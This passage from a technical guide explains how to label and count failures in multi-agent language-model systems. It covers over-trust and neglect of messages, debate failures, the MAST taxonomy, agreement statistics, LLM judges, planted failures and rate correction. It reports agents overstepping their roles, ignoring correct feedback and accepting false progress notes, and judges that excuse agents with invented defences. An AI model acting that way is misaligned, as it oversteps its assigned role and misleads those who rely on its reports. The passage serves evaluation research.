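The inequality holds on average, so a single overridden answer doesn't violate it. Even an ideal receiver would sometimes trust a usually reliable sender that was wrong. The result also requires the receiver to know how reliable the sender is. A receiver that could ignore the message but overestimated the sender's reliability would lose accuracy in the same way. When Gong and colleagues told gpt-4o-mini that the evidence took precedence over the draft, it still abandoned 16 of 64 correct answers, compared with 17 without the instruction. This makes it less likely that overestimating the sender explains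 all of the loss.

The receivers in this study had near-perfect evidence and questions with short, checkable answers. An agent with patchy search results might have better grounds for deferring to another agent.

### Right feedback that doesn't help

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite problem, in which models fail to make full use of correct feedback. A solver model attempted a question, and whenever it was wrong, a second model that knew the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The solver had up to ten more attempts. Every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models were 15 to 25 points short.

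Depending on the benchmark, an automatic labeller attributed between 62.8% and 100% of the remaining errors by two versions of Claude 3.7 to "feedback resistance", meaning that the solver failed to incorporate clear and accurate feedback. Neither overconfidence nor familiarity with the subject explained this.

The name "resistance" is slightly misleading because the category includes both solvers that disregard the advice and solvers that try to follow it and can't. On multiple-choice questions, some models kept returning to the same one or two wrong options, which looks more like disregard. The design also can't measure how often a solver adopts wrong advice. The feedback was meant to be right and was given only after wrong answers, so a solver that accepted all of it would have done very well.

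More recent results suggest that larger models take up feedback better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 95.6% of artificially damaged responses with feedback and 86.3% without it. A small model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. Of the responses each model would have failed to fix alone, at most 32% therefore stayed unfixed with feedback for the large model and 39% for the small one, a much smaller gap than the one between their overall fix rates with feedback. With feedback from real users, the same calculation gives 37% and 64%.

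An agent that keeps failing after a message such as "invalid value" may have read the message and still not know what to do. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested agents in text-based games where software rejected invalid moves. Feedback that gave the location of the error, the value found there and the permitted alternatives raised success by 42 to 44 points over raw error messages. Most of the gain disappeared when the feedback left out the alternatives.

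Repeating a mistake isn't proof of neglect either. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models repeated a failed tool call word for word on 19% of items after seeing it fail, although they would never have written that call before the attempt. Most of the effect came from the call's text being in the transcript, regardless of the error message's wording. These agents were copying from their context, so a more emphatic error message would probably not have helped.

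### Unreliable colleagues

The most recent models still have trouble with colleagues who give plausible but wrong replies. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, tested 13 models on 1,000 tasks. In each task, a main agent has to choose among three candidates and calculate a figure, using facts that only its colleagues hold. One colleague may then be unreliable in one of these ways:

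- A misaligned reply answers a slightly different question, for example by giving the result of an April security clearance when the task needs March.
- An incomplete reply is true but too vague, such as "5–30 years" of experience instead of 17.
- A missed request gets no reply until the main agent asks again.

| Main agent | Reliable colleagues | Misaligned | Incomplete | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
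| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 14.5% | 73.8% | 89.3% |

When a colleague did not answer a request, 12 of the 13 models lost at most 3.3 points, although some wasted several rounds waiting. Misaligned replies did far more damage, mainly because the main agent didn't question them. GPT-5.6 Sol followed up on 46.6% of these replies and Claude Opus 5 on 90.8%. The two were almost equally accurate with reliable colleagues, so testing them only under that condition would not have shown which one to trust with this work.

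These errors don't count towards $W$, because the main agent could never have solved the task alone and so had no correct answer to give up. They are still a form of excessive trust, and a labeller can spot them by comparing the date, place and definition in each reply with those in the request.

Noticing a misaligned reply isn't always enough for a model to recover from it. Huang and colleagues gave six models increasingly specific hints about such a reply, ending with the exact action to take. Four came close to their normal accuracy, but two remained far below it.

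### Ignored corrections in failed debates

In a debate, agents can neglect a right answer and trust a wrong one in the same round. Pitre and colleagues labelled 3,211 failed debates to see how this happens. A language model condensed each debate into a card listing the errors in every round, then proposed three to eight tags with supporting evidence. The researchers merged the tags into a list of error types under six headings. A debate could have several labels, and people checked a sample. The researchers also labelled 500 successful debates for comparison.

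| Error | Failed debates | Successful debates |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | 60% | 8% |
| Premature consensus | 71% | 20% |
| Reasoning errors | 35% | 35% |

Persistent wrong framing means the agents keep a mistaken view of the question even after a correction. The contrast with reasoning errors suggests that successful groups make just as many mistakes as failed ones but recover from them. 91.2% of successful debates contained at least one error, so finding an error in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure.

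The difference in how often failed and successful debates were labelled as wrong framing is probably smaller than it looks. The labelling prompt for failed debates was written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successful ones didn't reveal the outcome and allowed an empty list. The label also nearly implies failure, since a group that misunderstands the question to the end will rarely answer it correctly.

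Agents ignored corrections more often after an early agreement. But the reverse order was also more common than expected, since 60.4% of debates in which agents ignored a correction later reached a premature consensus, 1.22 times the expected share. Pitre and colleagues don't claim that either causes the other.

Giving agents explicit roles, such as sceptic or verifier, had no detectable effect on how often debates failed or how often agents ignored corrections. The comparison used paired runs on the same questions, but it corrected for 252 separate tests, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Unlike a coder and a reviewer, these agents also mostly worked on the same question instead of doing separate jobs. Access to documents had a much larger effect, cutting the failure rate on two question-answering benchmarks from 74.6% to 36.4%.

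When only a minority of agents started with the right answer, they usually failed to change the outcome. They failed in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%. If the minority gives in, the majority has failed to use a correct answer and the minority has adopted a wrong one. A single count of "ignored input" would record only the first of these errors.

### Which error costs more

The answer depends on what the receiver could do alone and on how good the sender is. The study by Gong and colleagues shows this well, because the same upstream model, gpt-4o-mini, sent messages to weaker and stronger receivers. These are the totals for receivers with their own evidence on four of the five benchmarks:

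| Receivers | Answers the message rescued | Answers it spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.2 | 146 | 93 |
| Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-plus | 56 | 181 |

The second group could answer more questions alone, so input from a weak agent could help it less and harm it more. Excessive trust is the larger problem for a strong agent that reads a weaker one's work and can check it. In the reverse case, when gpt-4o-mini read messages from other upstream models, the messages never lowered its average score and sometimes raised it by more than 20 points. A receiver that ignored its input would have missed those gains.

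Neglect also matters more when only the sender has the facts. The coder that can't open the sample file has no better source than the plan, and in *CooperBench* an agent that disregarded its partner's messages had no other way to learn about the partner's edits. But the results from Huang and colleagues show that such an agent can't simply believe every reply. It should use the message, but also check that it answers the agent's question.

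Feedback from tests and other software is usually right, so the main risk is that the agent fails to use it. If the software breaks, the main risk is that the agent trusts it. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), an agent scored 44.8 with a working search tool, 22.3 with no results, and 4.7 when the tool returned shuffled results.

Wrong adoption is the error to worry about for the reviewer of the household-expenses program. The reviewer's job is to catch the coder's mistakes, but it might accept a false note from the coder, such as "dates checked, all totals correct". Testing for this requires some programs with false notes, because a reviewer that accepts every note will look perfect if all the notes are true.

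## Labelling traces by hand and with a model

Once a team has settled what counts as a role violation or as ignored input, it has to apply those definitions to hundreds of traces. Reading them all takes too long, and an LLM judge that nobody has tested may be labelling something else entirely. The usual compromise is for people to label a sample and for a judge to label the rest:

1. Draw traces at random from every system, model and type of task that the count will cover, including successful runs.
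2. Have at least two people label the same traces without seeing each other's answers. Each failure gets its own yes or no, with a quoted line as evidence.
3. Measure agreement separately for each failure.
4. Discuss the disagreements and rewrite the definitions that caused them.
5. Repeat with new traces until agreement is good enough for the purpose.
6. Test the judge on human-labelled traces that nobody used to write its prompt, then run it on the rest.

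### The making of MAST

Cemri and colleagues followed much the same sequence but began without a list of failures. Six experts read 150 traces from five systems and described whatever went wrong. They compared new cases with earlier ones and continued until further traces showed no new kinds of failure, an approach social scientists call grounded theory. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them.

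Three annotators then tested the draft list. In each of three rounds, they labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements, and reworded, added, merged or removed modes. The discussions alone took about ten hours. In the final rounds, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

That agreement is high, but the three people had just spent hours settling what each definition meant. Somebody with only the written definitions would probably agree with them less. A later, harder test used traces from Magentic-One and OpenManus, two systems that had not been used to write the list. Kappa was 0.79 without further changes to the definitions. The sample must have been tiny, because the published set with labels from three experts has only 21 traces, and 15 of those are from the first three rounds.

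### Agreement beyond chance

Two labellers who answer no to nearly everything will agree most of the time, whether or not they can recognise the failure. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of traces they agree on, and $p_e$ is the share you'd expect if each kept their own rate of flagging but chose which traces to flag at random.

Suppose two people check 100 traces for overstepping. Both flag the same 2 traces, and each flags 1 more that the other doesn't. They agree on 98 traces, so $p_o = 0.98$. Each flags 3%, so

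$$p_e = 0.03^2 + 0.97^2 \approx 0.942, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.98 - 0.942}{1 - 0.942} \approx 0.66.$$

The 98% agreement comes mostly from traces that neither labeller flagged. The labellers agreed on only two of the four traces that at least one of them flagged. If the failure were common, with 49 traces flagged by both labellers and one more flagged by each alone, agreement would still be 98% but kappa would be 0.96.

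Kappa is also unstable when a failure is rare. It drops from 0.66 to 0.39 if one labeller withdraws a single flag that both had given, and rises to 0.85 if one adds the flag that only the other had given. A report should therefore give kappa along with the counts behind it (flagged by both labellers, by each alone and by neither).

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a rule-based program that labels faulty tool calls. The program agreed with a person on 24 of 27 cases (89%, kappa 0.61). It flagged none of the 21 cases that the person called clean, but with so few cases its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 13%. It caught 3 of the 6 faulty cases, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

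Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report a more extreme case in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They used Mistral-24B to judge whether each of 660 customer-service runs had failed, and it labelled 99% of them as failures. Since 596 runs had failed, the judge was right about 90% of the time, but its verdicts gave almost no information about which runs had failed. The probabilities it gave for its verdicts didn't separate failures from successes either.

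### Handing the work to an LLM judge

The MAST judge is OpenAI's o1, prompted with the trace, the definitions, and examples from the human-labelled traces. Cemri and colleagues compared its answers with the experts' on traces they had held back.

| o1 judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 89% | 68% | 62% | 0.58 |
| With examples | 94% | 83% | 77% | 0.77 |

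Precision is the share of the judge's flags that the experts agreed with, and recall is the share of the experts' flags that the judge found. The examples cut missed failures from 38% to 23%, a much bigger improvement than the accuracy column shows. Accuracy was high from the start because most of the answers were no. The figures are consistent only if about 16% of the answers were yes, or roughly two failures per trace, so a judge that always answered no would have been 84% accurate.

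The judge cost about $1.80 per trace on average, ranging from $0.37 for AppWorld to $4.14 for OpenManus, mostly because the traces differ in length. At those rates, labelling all 1,642 traces in the MAST collection would cost about $2,900. The experts' first reading of 150 traces took at least 120 hours, though they were also working out the categories.

A judge that can only read has to rely on the agent's account of what happened. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), the judge could also run code and tests in a sandbox. It decided whether a failure on a software benchmark was the agent's fault or due to a defect in the task. Human labellers agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.93, and the best judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox, reached 0.83. Running code didn't help every model equally.

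The weaker judges in that study mostly erred in the agent's favour, blaming the task and constructing plausible defences. A judge of role violations could easily do the same, for example by excusing a reviewer's rewrite because the new program works. Labelling more traces won't cancel out a one-sided error, so the test on human labels should count misses and false alarms separately. The next section uses both counts to correct a measured rate.

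### Fourteen failure modes in one score

The judge's 77% recall is for all 14 MAST modes combined. Role violations make up only 1.5% of the failures in the MAST data and ignored input 1.9%, so a judge that found 80% of the other failures and none of these would still have 77% recall. The validation traces were unlikely to reveal this, because 21 traces with about two failures each would contain, on average, fewer than one case of each mode.

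The judge may miss role violations. In the ChatDev and MetaGPT runs that Cemri and colleagues used to compare successes with failures, it flagged no role violations or ignored input. This is surprising for ChatDev, because the team had itself labelled it a role violation when the chief product officer closed discussions early. They may have seen this in other runs, but we can't rule out from a pooled score that the judge fails to recognise it.

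Cemri and colleagues warn that an automatic judge may confuse failure modes with similar symptoms. The labels for some pairs of modes have a correlation of up to 0.63, which might reflect this confusion or failures that really occur together, as when a coder that ignores the plan goes on to repeat the planner's work. To tell which, a person can read a few dozen traces in which the judge marked both modes and check whether each label has its own evidence.

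A team that wants to count overstepping therefore has to test its judge on overstepping, which takes a fair number of real cases. If the judge finds 24 out of 30, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 61% to 92%, and with fewer cases it would be wider. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find these cases. In 100 ChatDev runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the MAST judge flagged 4 role violations. At that rate, finding 30 would take about 750 traces.

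To find extra cases, a team can have a script pick out suspicious turns, such as reviews that contain new code, and add a random selection of the turns that the script did not select. This is probably better than using runs with a weaker model, whose violations may be more blatant than those of the model the team uses. Such runs can still supply cases, and with CodeLlama 7B in the same system, the judge flagged 45 role violations in 100 runs. The enriched sample does not show how common the failure is, so it has to stay separate from the random sample used to estimate the rate.

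### Describing errors before seeing the list

High agreement between annotators doesn't show that a list of failure modes is complete. Two people can apply the same 14 labels consistently and both miss a failure that has no label. The annotators in the MAST rounds could propose new failure modes, but they saw the existing list from the start.

In their October 2026 study of debates between agents, Pitre and colleagues directly tested how well their categories covered the errors. They drew 200 failed debates at random and had three people annotate each one. The annotators described in their own words what had gone wrong, without having seen the categories. The researchers then matched these descriptions to their list and found that 93.4% of the errors fitted one of its specific labels and 98.1% fitted one of its six broad headings.

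The annotators then saw the list for the first time and chose every label that applied. Pitre and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two people share divided by the number that either of them used. If one person marks "premature consensus" and "ignored correction" and the other marks only the first, the index is 0.5. The annotators' agreement was 0.73 for specific labels and 0.82 for broad headings. Measured against the final human labels, the automatic labels had an F1 of 0.84 for specific labels and 0.91 for broad headings.

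These results aren't comparable with MAST's kappa, because the Jaccard index doesn't correct for chance agreement. Recovery errors occurred in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus errors in 83.4%, so two people who marked both headings every time without reading would agree perfectly and usually be right. The coverage figures also depend on how generously the researchers matched descriptions to labels. Still, asking for descriptions first takes little effort and is worth copying, because descriptions that fit no label show which labels are missing.

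For a team starting from nothing, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a shorter version, in which the team writes free-form notes on at least 100 traces, records the first failure in each that led to later ones, and groups the notes into five to ten themes. This is a good way to decide what to repair first, but it would undercount role violations and ignored input, because these often come after another mistake. If the coder misreads the dates and the reviewer then rewrites the program, the note for that trace would mention only the coder's mistake.

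### Planting failures on purpose

Another way to get labels is to cause the failures. In *AEGIS*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with successful runs, using settings meant to make them repeatable. A second model then made chosen agents commit chosen MAST failures by altering their prompts or replacing their answers. The dataset kept the altered runs that failed, labelled with their planted failures. It contains 9,533 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, with an average of 2.6 planted failures per run.

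This is also a partial independent check on the MAST categories, because Kong and colleagues had three experts assign MAST modes to 100 of the runs without seeing the planted labels. The experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.85 and with the planted labels at 0.81, so people outside the Berkeley team can apply the modes consistently. This doesn't test the labels on MAST's own traces, and a planted failure may be easier to recognise than one that arises by itself.

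Planted labels can also be wrong. A run qualifies if it fails, which shows that the changes together did damage but not that each planted failure happened as intended. For example, an agent told to withhold information might pass it on anyway, while another planted error makes the run fail.

Language models appear to be much worse than the experts at applying these labels. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, who developed *ASCon*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an F1 of 22% at naming the planted modes and Gemini 3.1 Flash had 23%, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Part of the gap between people and models must come from the task, since the experts had to name the root cause, while the models had to list every planted mode. But these scores are a good reason not to assume that a recent model can apply all 14 definitions without examples.

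### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

Kong and colleagues argue that their planted runs look realistic. They turned each trace into a vector with a small text encoder and compared the average vectors of three datasets. The average for the planted runs was 0.52 away from the average for one set of natural failures, and the averages for the two sets of natural failures were 0.49 apart. This is weak evidence, because an encoder like this mostly captures what a conversation is about. A debate on a geometry problem will get roughly the same vector whether its mistake is planted or natural.

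Role violations make up 7.3% of the planted failures and ignored input 6.7%, several times their shares in MAST. This helps in training a judge on rare modes, but the artificial mix makes the data unsuitable for estimating how often those modes occur.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that the wording of a single step can reveal a planted error. They examined *Who&When Pro* (2026), a collection of 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection keeps only the errors that turn success into failure, so its labels are more likely than most to identify a cause. Yet in the two agent systems that record their reasoning, a simple word-counting classifier found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. It looked at each step in isolation, so it couldn't have detected,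 for instance, that an agent was about to move a book it had never found.

An even simpler rule worked on one of those systems. The agent's steps after the injected error contained no reasoning, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao trained small judges on these labels, and the judges scored nearly 100%, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps with ordinary reasoning about the task, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, because they had learned to find where the reasoning stopped. The scores of judges that hadn't trained on the labels fell by at most 9 points.

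The clearest comparison comes from AFTraj, a dataset of 108 planted failures and 55 natural ones. The table shows how often each of four methods identified the right turn.

| Method | Planted | Natural | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one turn's words | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Classifier trained on a model's internal values | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
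| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The word classifier ties with GPT-4.1 overall only because the overall score combines planted and natural failures. GPT-4.1 is far ahead on the natural ones. Planting doesn't explain the whole difference between results on planted and natural failures, because the two groups also came mostly from different kinds of task. Among agentic tasks alone, the performance of the two trained classifiers dropped much less from planted to natural failures.

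Planted failures are most useful as a minimum requirement. A team can edit 30 traces so that the reviewer supplies a new program, then count how many the judge flags. A judge that misses many of them isn't ready, and one that finds them all still has to pass a test on natural cases.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

Labels for whole traces don't show where a failure started. The 2025 dataset *Who&When* made finding that point a standard task. It defines the decisive step as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, and contains 184 failures with human labels, according to Qi and colleagues. The best automatic method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

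Newer models are only slightly better at finding the step. Jiang and colleagues tested several on *Who&When* and on TracerTraj, a dataset from *AgenTracer* (2026) whose labels come from replaying runs and injecting faults. They trained their own small model, *ASCon*, on TracerTraj and did not train it further for *Who&When*.

| Method | TracerTraj: agent | TracerTraj: step | *Who&When*: agent | *Who&When*: step |
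|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.3% | 32.7% | 58.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 62.0% | 23.3% | 53.8% | 22.8% |
| *ASCon* | 81.0% | 63.3% | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with *ASCon*'s predictions | not tested | not tested | 67.4% | 43.5% |

*ASCon*'s accuracy at identifying the step falls by two thirds on the unfamiliar dataset. Even there, adding its predictions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prompt nearly doubles the larger model's score. Presumably the two models make different mistakes, and a list of likely steps saves the larger one from searching the whole trace. Even this combination names the wrong step more often than the right one.

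Before trusting any such score, it's worth checking what a rule that reads nothing would get. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. They recommend scoring three rules (first, middle and last step) on half of the runs, choosing the best, and measuring its accuracy $A_{\text{pos}}$ on the other half. The result to report is then

$$L = \text{Acc} - A_{\text{pos}},$$

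where Acc is the method's own accuracy. A method with 70% accuracy has gained only 3 points if the last-step rule gets 67%. Several published methods keep a clear advantage after this correction, but the methods that Naagarajan and Streif tested gained nothing on runs in which the agent simply gave up.

The last-step rule does so well partly because of how people write the labels. When an agent gives up, no single action ruined the run, so labellers by convention mark the point where it stopped. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and looked for a step after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 (11%) had one, and on those the last-step rule was close to chance. The labelling instructions therefore need a "no decisive step" option, or labellers will have to invent a decisive step for most runs of this kind.

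Scores for naming the agents at fault have a similar loophole. Several agents can be at fault in an *AEGIS* run, and Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent in every run gave an F1 of 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of runs, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

Counting only decisive steps also misses many role violations. Suppose the coder swaps the dates, and the reviewer accepts the program without running it. Correcting either mistake would have made the run succeed, so the decisive step is the coder's, which came first. But the reviewer also broke its contract, and a team that counted only decisive steps would not learn that its reviews don't work.

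Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object more generally, in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, that labels on finished transcripts are enough to count overstepping but can't show that it made the runs fail. Showing that requires an ablation test that starts from a restored state.

A restored run can behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of each state always behaved alike, but when tools failed 20% of the time, they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 states. The saved state had left out the environment's position in the random number sequence. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. A team that reruns its traces should therefore first compare an unedited restored run with the original, since comparing copies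 with each other would have missed this error.

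## Turning labels into rates

MAST puts role violations at 1.5%, whereas Yang and colleagues found overstepping in 42.67% of the tasks they gave to ChatDev. MAST should find more cases, because its definition is broader. The two figures measure different things, but that explains only part of the gap.

### Shares of labels and rates per run

MAST's 1.5% is a share of all the failure labels in the collection. Its 14 percentages add up to 100, which they wouldn't if each were the share of runs with a particular failure, because one run can contain several failures.

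A failure mode's share of all labels, multiplied by the average number of labels per run, gives its rate per run, because the judge marks each failure mode at most once per run. When Cemri and colleagues ran AG2 with GPT-4o, the judge gave an average of 2.2 labels per run on school arithmetic, 2.7 on general-knowledge questions and 3.1 on olympiad problems. If the whole collection has a similar number of labels per run, role violations occur in 3% to 5% of runs, and ignored input (1.9% of labels) in 4% to 6%.

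The 42.67% is already a rate per task, since 512 of 1,200 tasks had at least one agent trajectory that contained overstepping. There were 987 such trajectories, nearly two per affected task. If they had been spread across tasks at random, more than half of the tasks would have had one, so overstepping clusters in particular tasks. Perhaps some requests confuse several agents, or one agent's breach leads to another's.

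Cemri and colleagues also published counts for 400 runs with open models, 100 for each combination of system and model. The shares below are calculated from those counts.

| System and model | Role violation: runs | Role violation: share of labels | Ignored input: runs | Ignored input: share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4% | 1.4% | 2% | 0.7% |
| ChatDev, CodeLlama 7B | 45% | 5.6% | 42% | 5.2% |
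| MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1% | 0.5% | 12% | 5.6% |
| MetaGPT, CodeLlama 7B | 12% | 2.1% | 40% | 6.9% |

In MetaGPT, ignored input is more than three times as common with CodeLlama, the weaker model, as with Qwen, but its share of labels hardly changes because most other mistakes are also more common. A mistake can even affect more runs while its share of labels falls. Incomplete verification affected 51 runs with Qwen and 55 with CodeLlama, but its share of labels fell from 24% to 9%.

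The first row still shows a large gap, even with the same unit and the same system. The MAST judge flagged 4% of runs, while Yang and colleagues flagged 42.67% of tasks. Yang's team used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, which probably matters, but even their 14-billion version overstepped in 35.8% of tasks. The tasks also differed, and the MAST runs involved familiar programs such as chess and Sudoku, which may give the chief executive and product officer agents less to disagree about.

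Most of the remaining difference may well come from the detector. The MAST judge checks for 14 kinds of failure at once, while the other judge checks only for overstepping. Running both judges on the same hundred traces would show how much the choice of judge changes the rate.

### Choosing what to count

Suppose the household-expenses team runs its three agents 200 times, with an average of 12 turns per run. Labellers find overstepping in 60 turns, which belong to 36 trajectories in 30 runs. They also label every other kind of failure in each run, for 400 labels in all. Users file 25 bug reports, one of which is about an agent doing another agent's job.

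| Unit | Overstepping | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure label | 30 of 400 | 7.5% | How much of the recorded trouble is overstepping? |
| Turn | 60 of 2,400 | 2.5% | How often does a single turn overstep? |
| Trajectory | 36 of 600 | 6% | How often does an agent overstep in its part of a run? |
| Run | 30 of 200 | 15% | How often does a user get a run with overstepping in it? |
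| Bug report | 1 of 25 | 4% | How much of what users complain about is overstepping? |

All five rates are correct. The rate per run is usually the best one to report first, but long runs give agents more chances to overstep, so a comparison of systems with different run lengths needs the rate per turn as well.

Each label's share of the total helps a team decide what to repair first, but it is a poor way to judge a repair. If 200 of the 400 labels are format violations and a better output template removes them all, the share for overstepping doubles to 15%, even though agents overstep as often as before.

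Converting one rate into another requires knowing how the cases cluster. With 12 turns in each run, the 60 turns could fill five runs completely or fall in 60 different ones, so the rate per run could be anywhere from 2.5% to 30%. The same applies to rates per role. Yang and colleagues report that ChatDev's two executives and its code reviewer overstepped in 35.7%, 31.9% and 18.5% of SWE-Dev tasks. At least one of the three therefore overstepped in between 35.7% and 86.1% of tasks, depending on how much those tasks overlap.

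Input neglect should be measured per successful handoff rather than per run, because an agent can only neglect input that reached it. Suppose the plan reaches the coder's prompt in 160 of the 200 runs and the coder ignores it in 24. That is 12% of runs but 15% of successful handoffs. If the team then fixes delivery so that every plan arrives, and the coder still ignores 15% of them, it will ignore 30 plans. The rate per run will rise to 15% and make it look as if the fix increased neglect, even though the rate per handoff hasn't changed.

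### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

When a judge does the counting, the share of runs it flags is not the share of runs with the failure. Let $p$ be the true rate and $q$ the share flagged. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of real cases that the judge flags (the same thing as recall). Specificity, $Sp$, is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. The flags consist of real cases that the judge caught and clean runs that it flagged by mistake:

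$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp).$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists use this correction for imperfect medical tests, under the name Rogan–Gladen estimator.

The MAST judge's recall was 77%, and its published accuracy and precision imply a specificity of about 0.972. Suppose both figures hold for a failure that occurs in 2% of runs. The judge then flags

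$$0.02 \times 0.77 + 0.98 \times 0.028 \approx 4.3\%$$

of runs, more than twice the true rate, and nearly two flags in three are false. For common failures the error goes the other way, because missed cases outnumber false alarms. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of about 11%.

For ChatDev, the formula changes CodeLlama's role violation rate from 45% to 57% and Qwen's from 4% to 1.6%. Qwen's rate for ignored input changes from 2% to −1.1%. The negative value means the judge flagged fewer runs than expected from false alarms alone, which easily happens by chance in 100 runs. Since a true rate can't be below zero, it is sensible to report zero, with an interval.

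These corrected figures only illustrate the method. The recall and specificity are averages over all 14 modes, and Cemri and colleagues measured them on their last round of hand labelling, which covered only five traces. The published percentages are consistent with the judge finding ten of about 13 real failures and raising two false alarms. With so few cases, the false-alarm rate could be from about 1% to 10%. At the upper end, false alarms alone could account for every role violation the judge flagged in the Qwen runs.

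*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* contains the numbers needed to test the formula, although they come from bug reports rather than traces. The researchers used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to find reports about multi-agent problems. In a pilot with 500 reports, people found 102, the model flagged 110, and the people and the model disagreed on 48. So the model made 82 correct flags, raised 28 false alarms and missed 20 reports, which gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 93%.

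The model then flagged 2,335 of all 22,848 reports, or 10.2%. The formula predicts about 990 real cases, roughly 800 of them among the flagged reports. The researchers checked the flagged reports by hand and confirmed 944. The share of flags that were right fell from 75% in the pilot to 40% in the full set, as expected when real cases are rarer.

The prediction is fairly good, though perhaps by luck. The model flagged 22% of the pilot reports, which is so far from 10.2% that either the pilot sample wasn't random or the filter changed. The researchers mention refining their prompt, and a new prompt can have different error rates. A team that changes its judge's prompt or model should measure sensitivity and specificity again.

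The formula also requires the right kind of validation sample. Yang and colleagues checked their judge on 50 trajectories that it had called overstepping and 50 that it had called proper. A sample chosen by the judge's own answers doesn't give sensitivity or specificity directly. It gives the share of flags that are right, $a$, and the share of unflagged trajectories that are really clean, $b$. The correction is then

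$$p = q\,a + (1-q)(1-b).$$

Agreement for the code reviewer was 96%, or four errors in 100. Suppose the sample was evenly split between flagged and unflagged trajectories, and the judge flags 18.5% of all the reviewer's trajectories. If all four errors were false alarms, the true rate is 17.0%. If all four were misses, it is 25.0%, because each unflagged trajectory in the sample represents many more trajectories than each flagged one does. Both cases give the same agreement figure, so it should be reported with the number of errors of each kind.

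### Putting an interval on the result

A corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons. The judged runs are a sample, and so are the hand-labelled runs that supply the sensitivity and specificity. If the judge reads $n$ runs, and people have separately labelled $n_1$ runs with the failure and $n_0$ without it, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{n_0}}.$$

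Suppose the judge flags overstepping in 80 of 1,000 runs. On hand-labelled runs, it caught 40 of 50 real cases and wrongly flagged 6 of 150 clean runs. The corrected rate is $(0.08 - 0.04)/0.76 \approx 5.3\%$, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 9.8%. The uncorrected rate is 8.0%, with an interval from 6.3% to 9.7%. This interval is narrower, but it excludes 5.3%, the best estimate of the true rate.

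Most of the uncertainty comes from the 150 clean runs, because a small error in the false-alarm rate affects nearly every run the judge reads. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, labelling 600 clean runs would narrow the interval to between 2.2% and 8.3%. Having the judge read 10,000 runs instead of 1,000 would leave the interval at 1.2% to 9.3%. So for a rare failure, the next hour of labelling is better spent on clean runs, which are also the easiest to find.

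The approximation is rough when a count is as low as six. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the rate for each, makes fewer assumptions. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, label individual steps but resample whole trajectories, 2,000 times. This is sensible because steps in the same run tend to go wrong together, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. A team that runs each task several times should resample tasks for the same reason. The interval covers the judge's errors only if each draw also resamples the hand-labelled runs.

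### Comparing successful and failed runs

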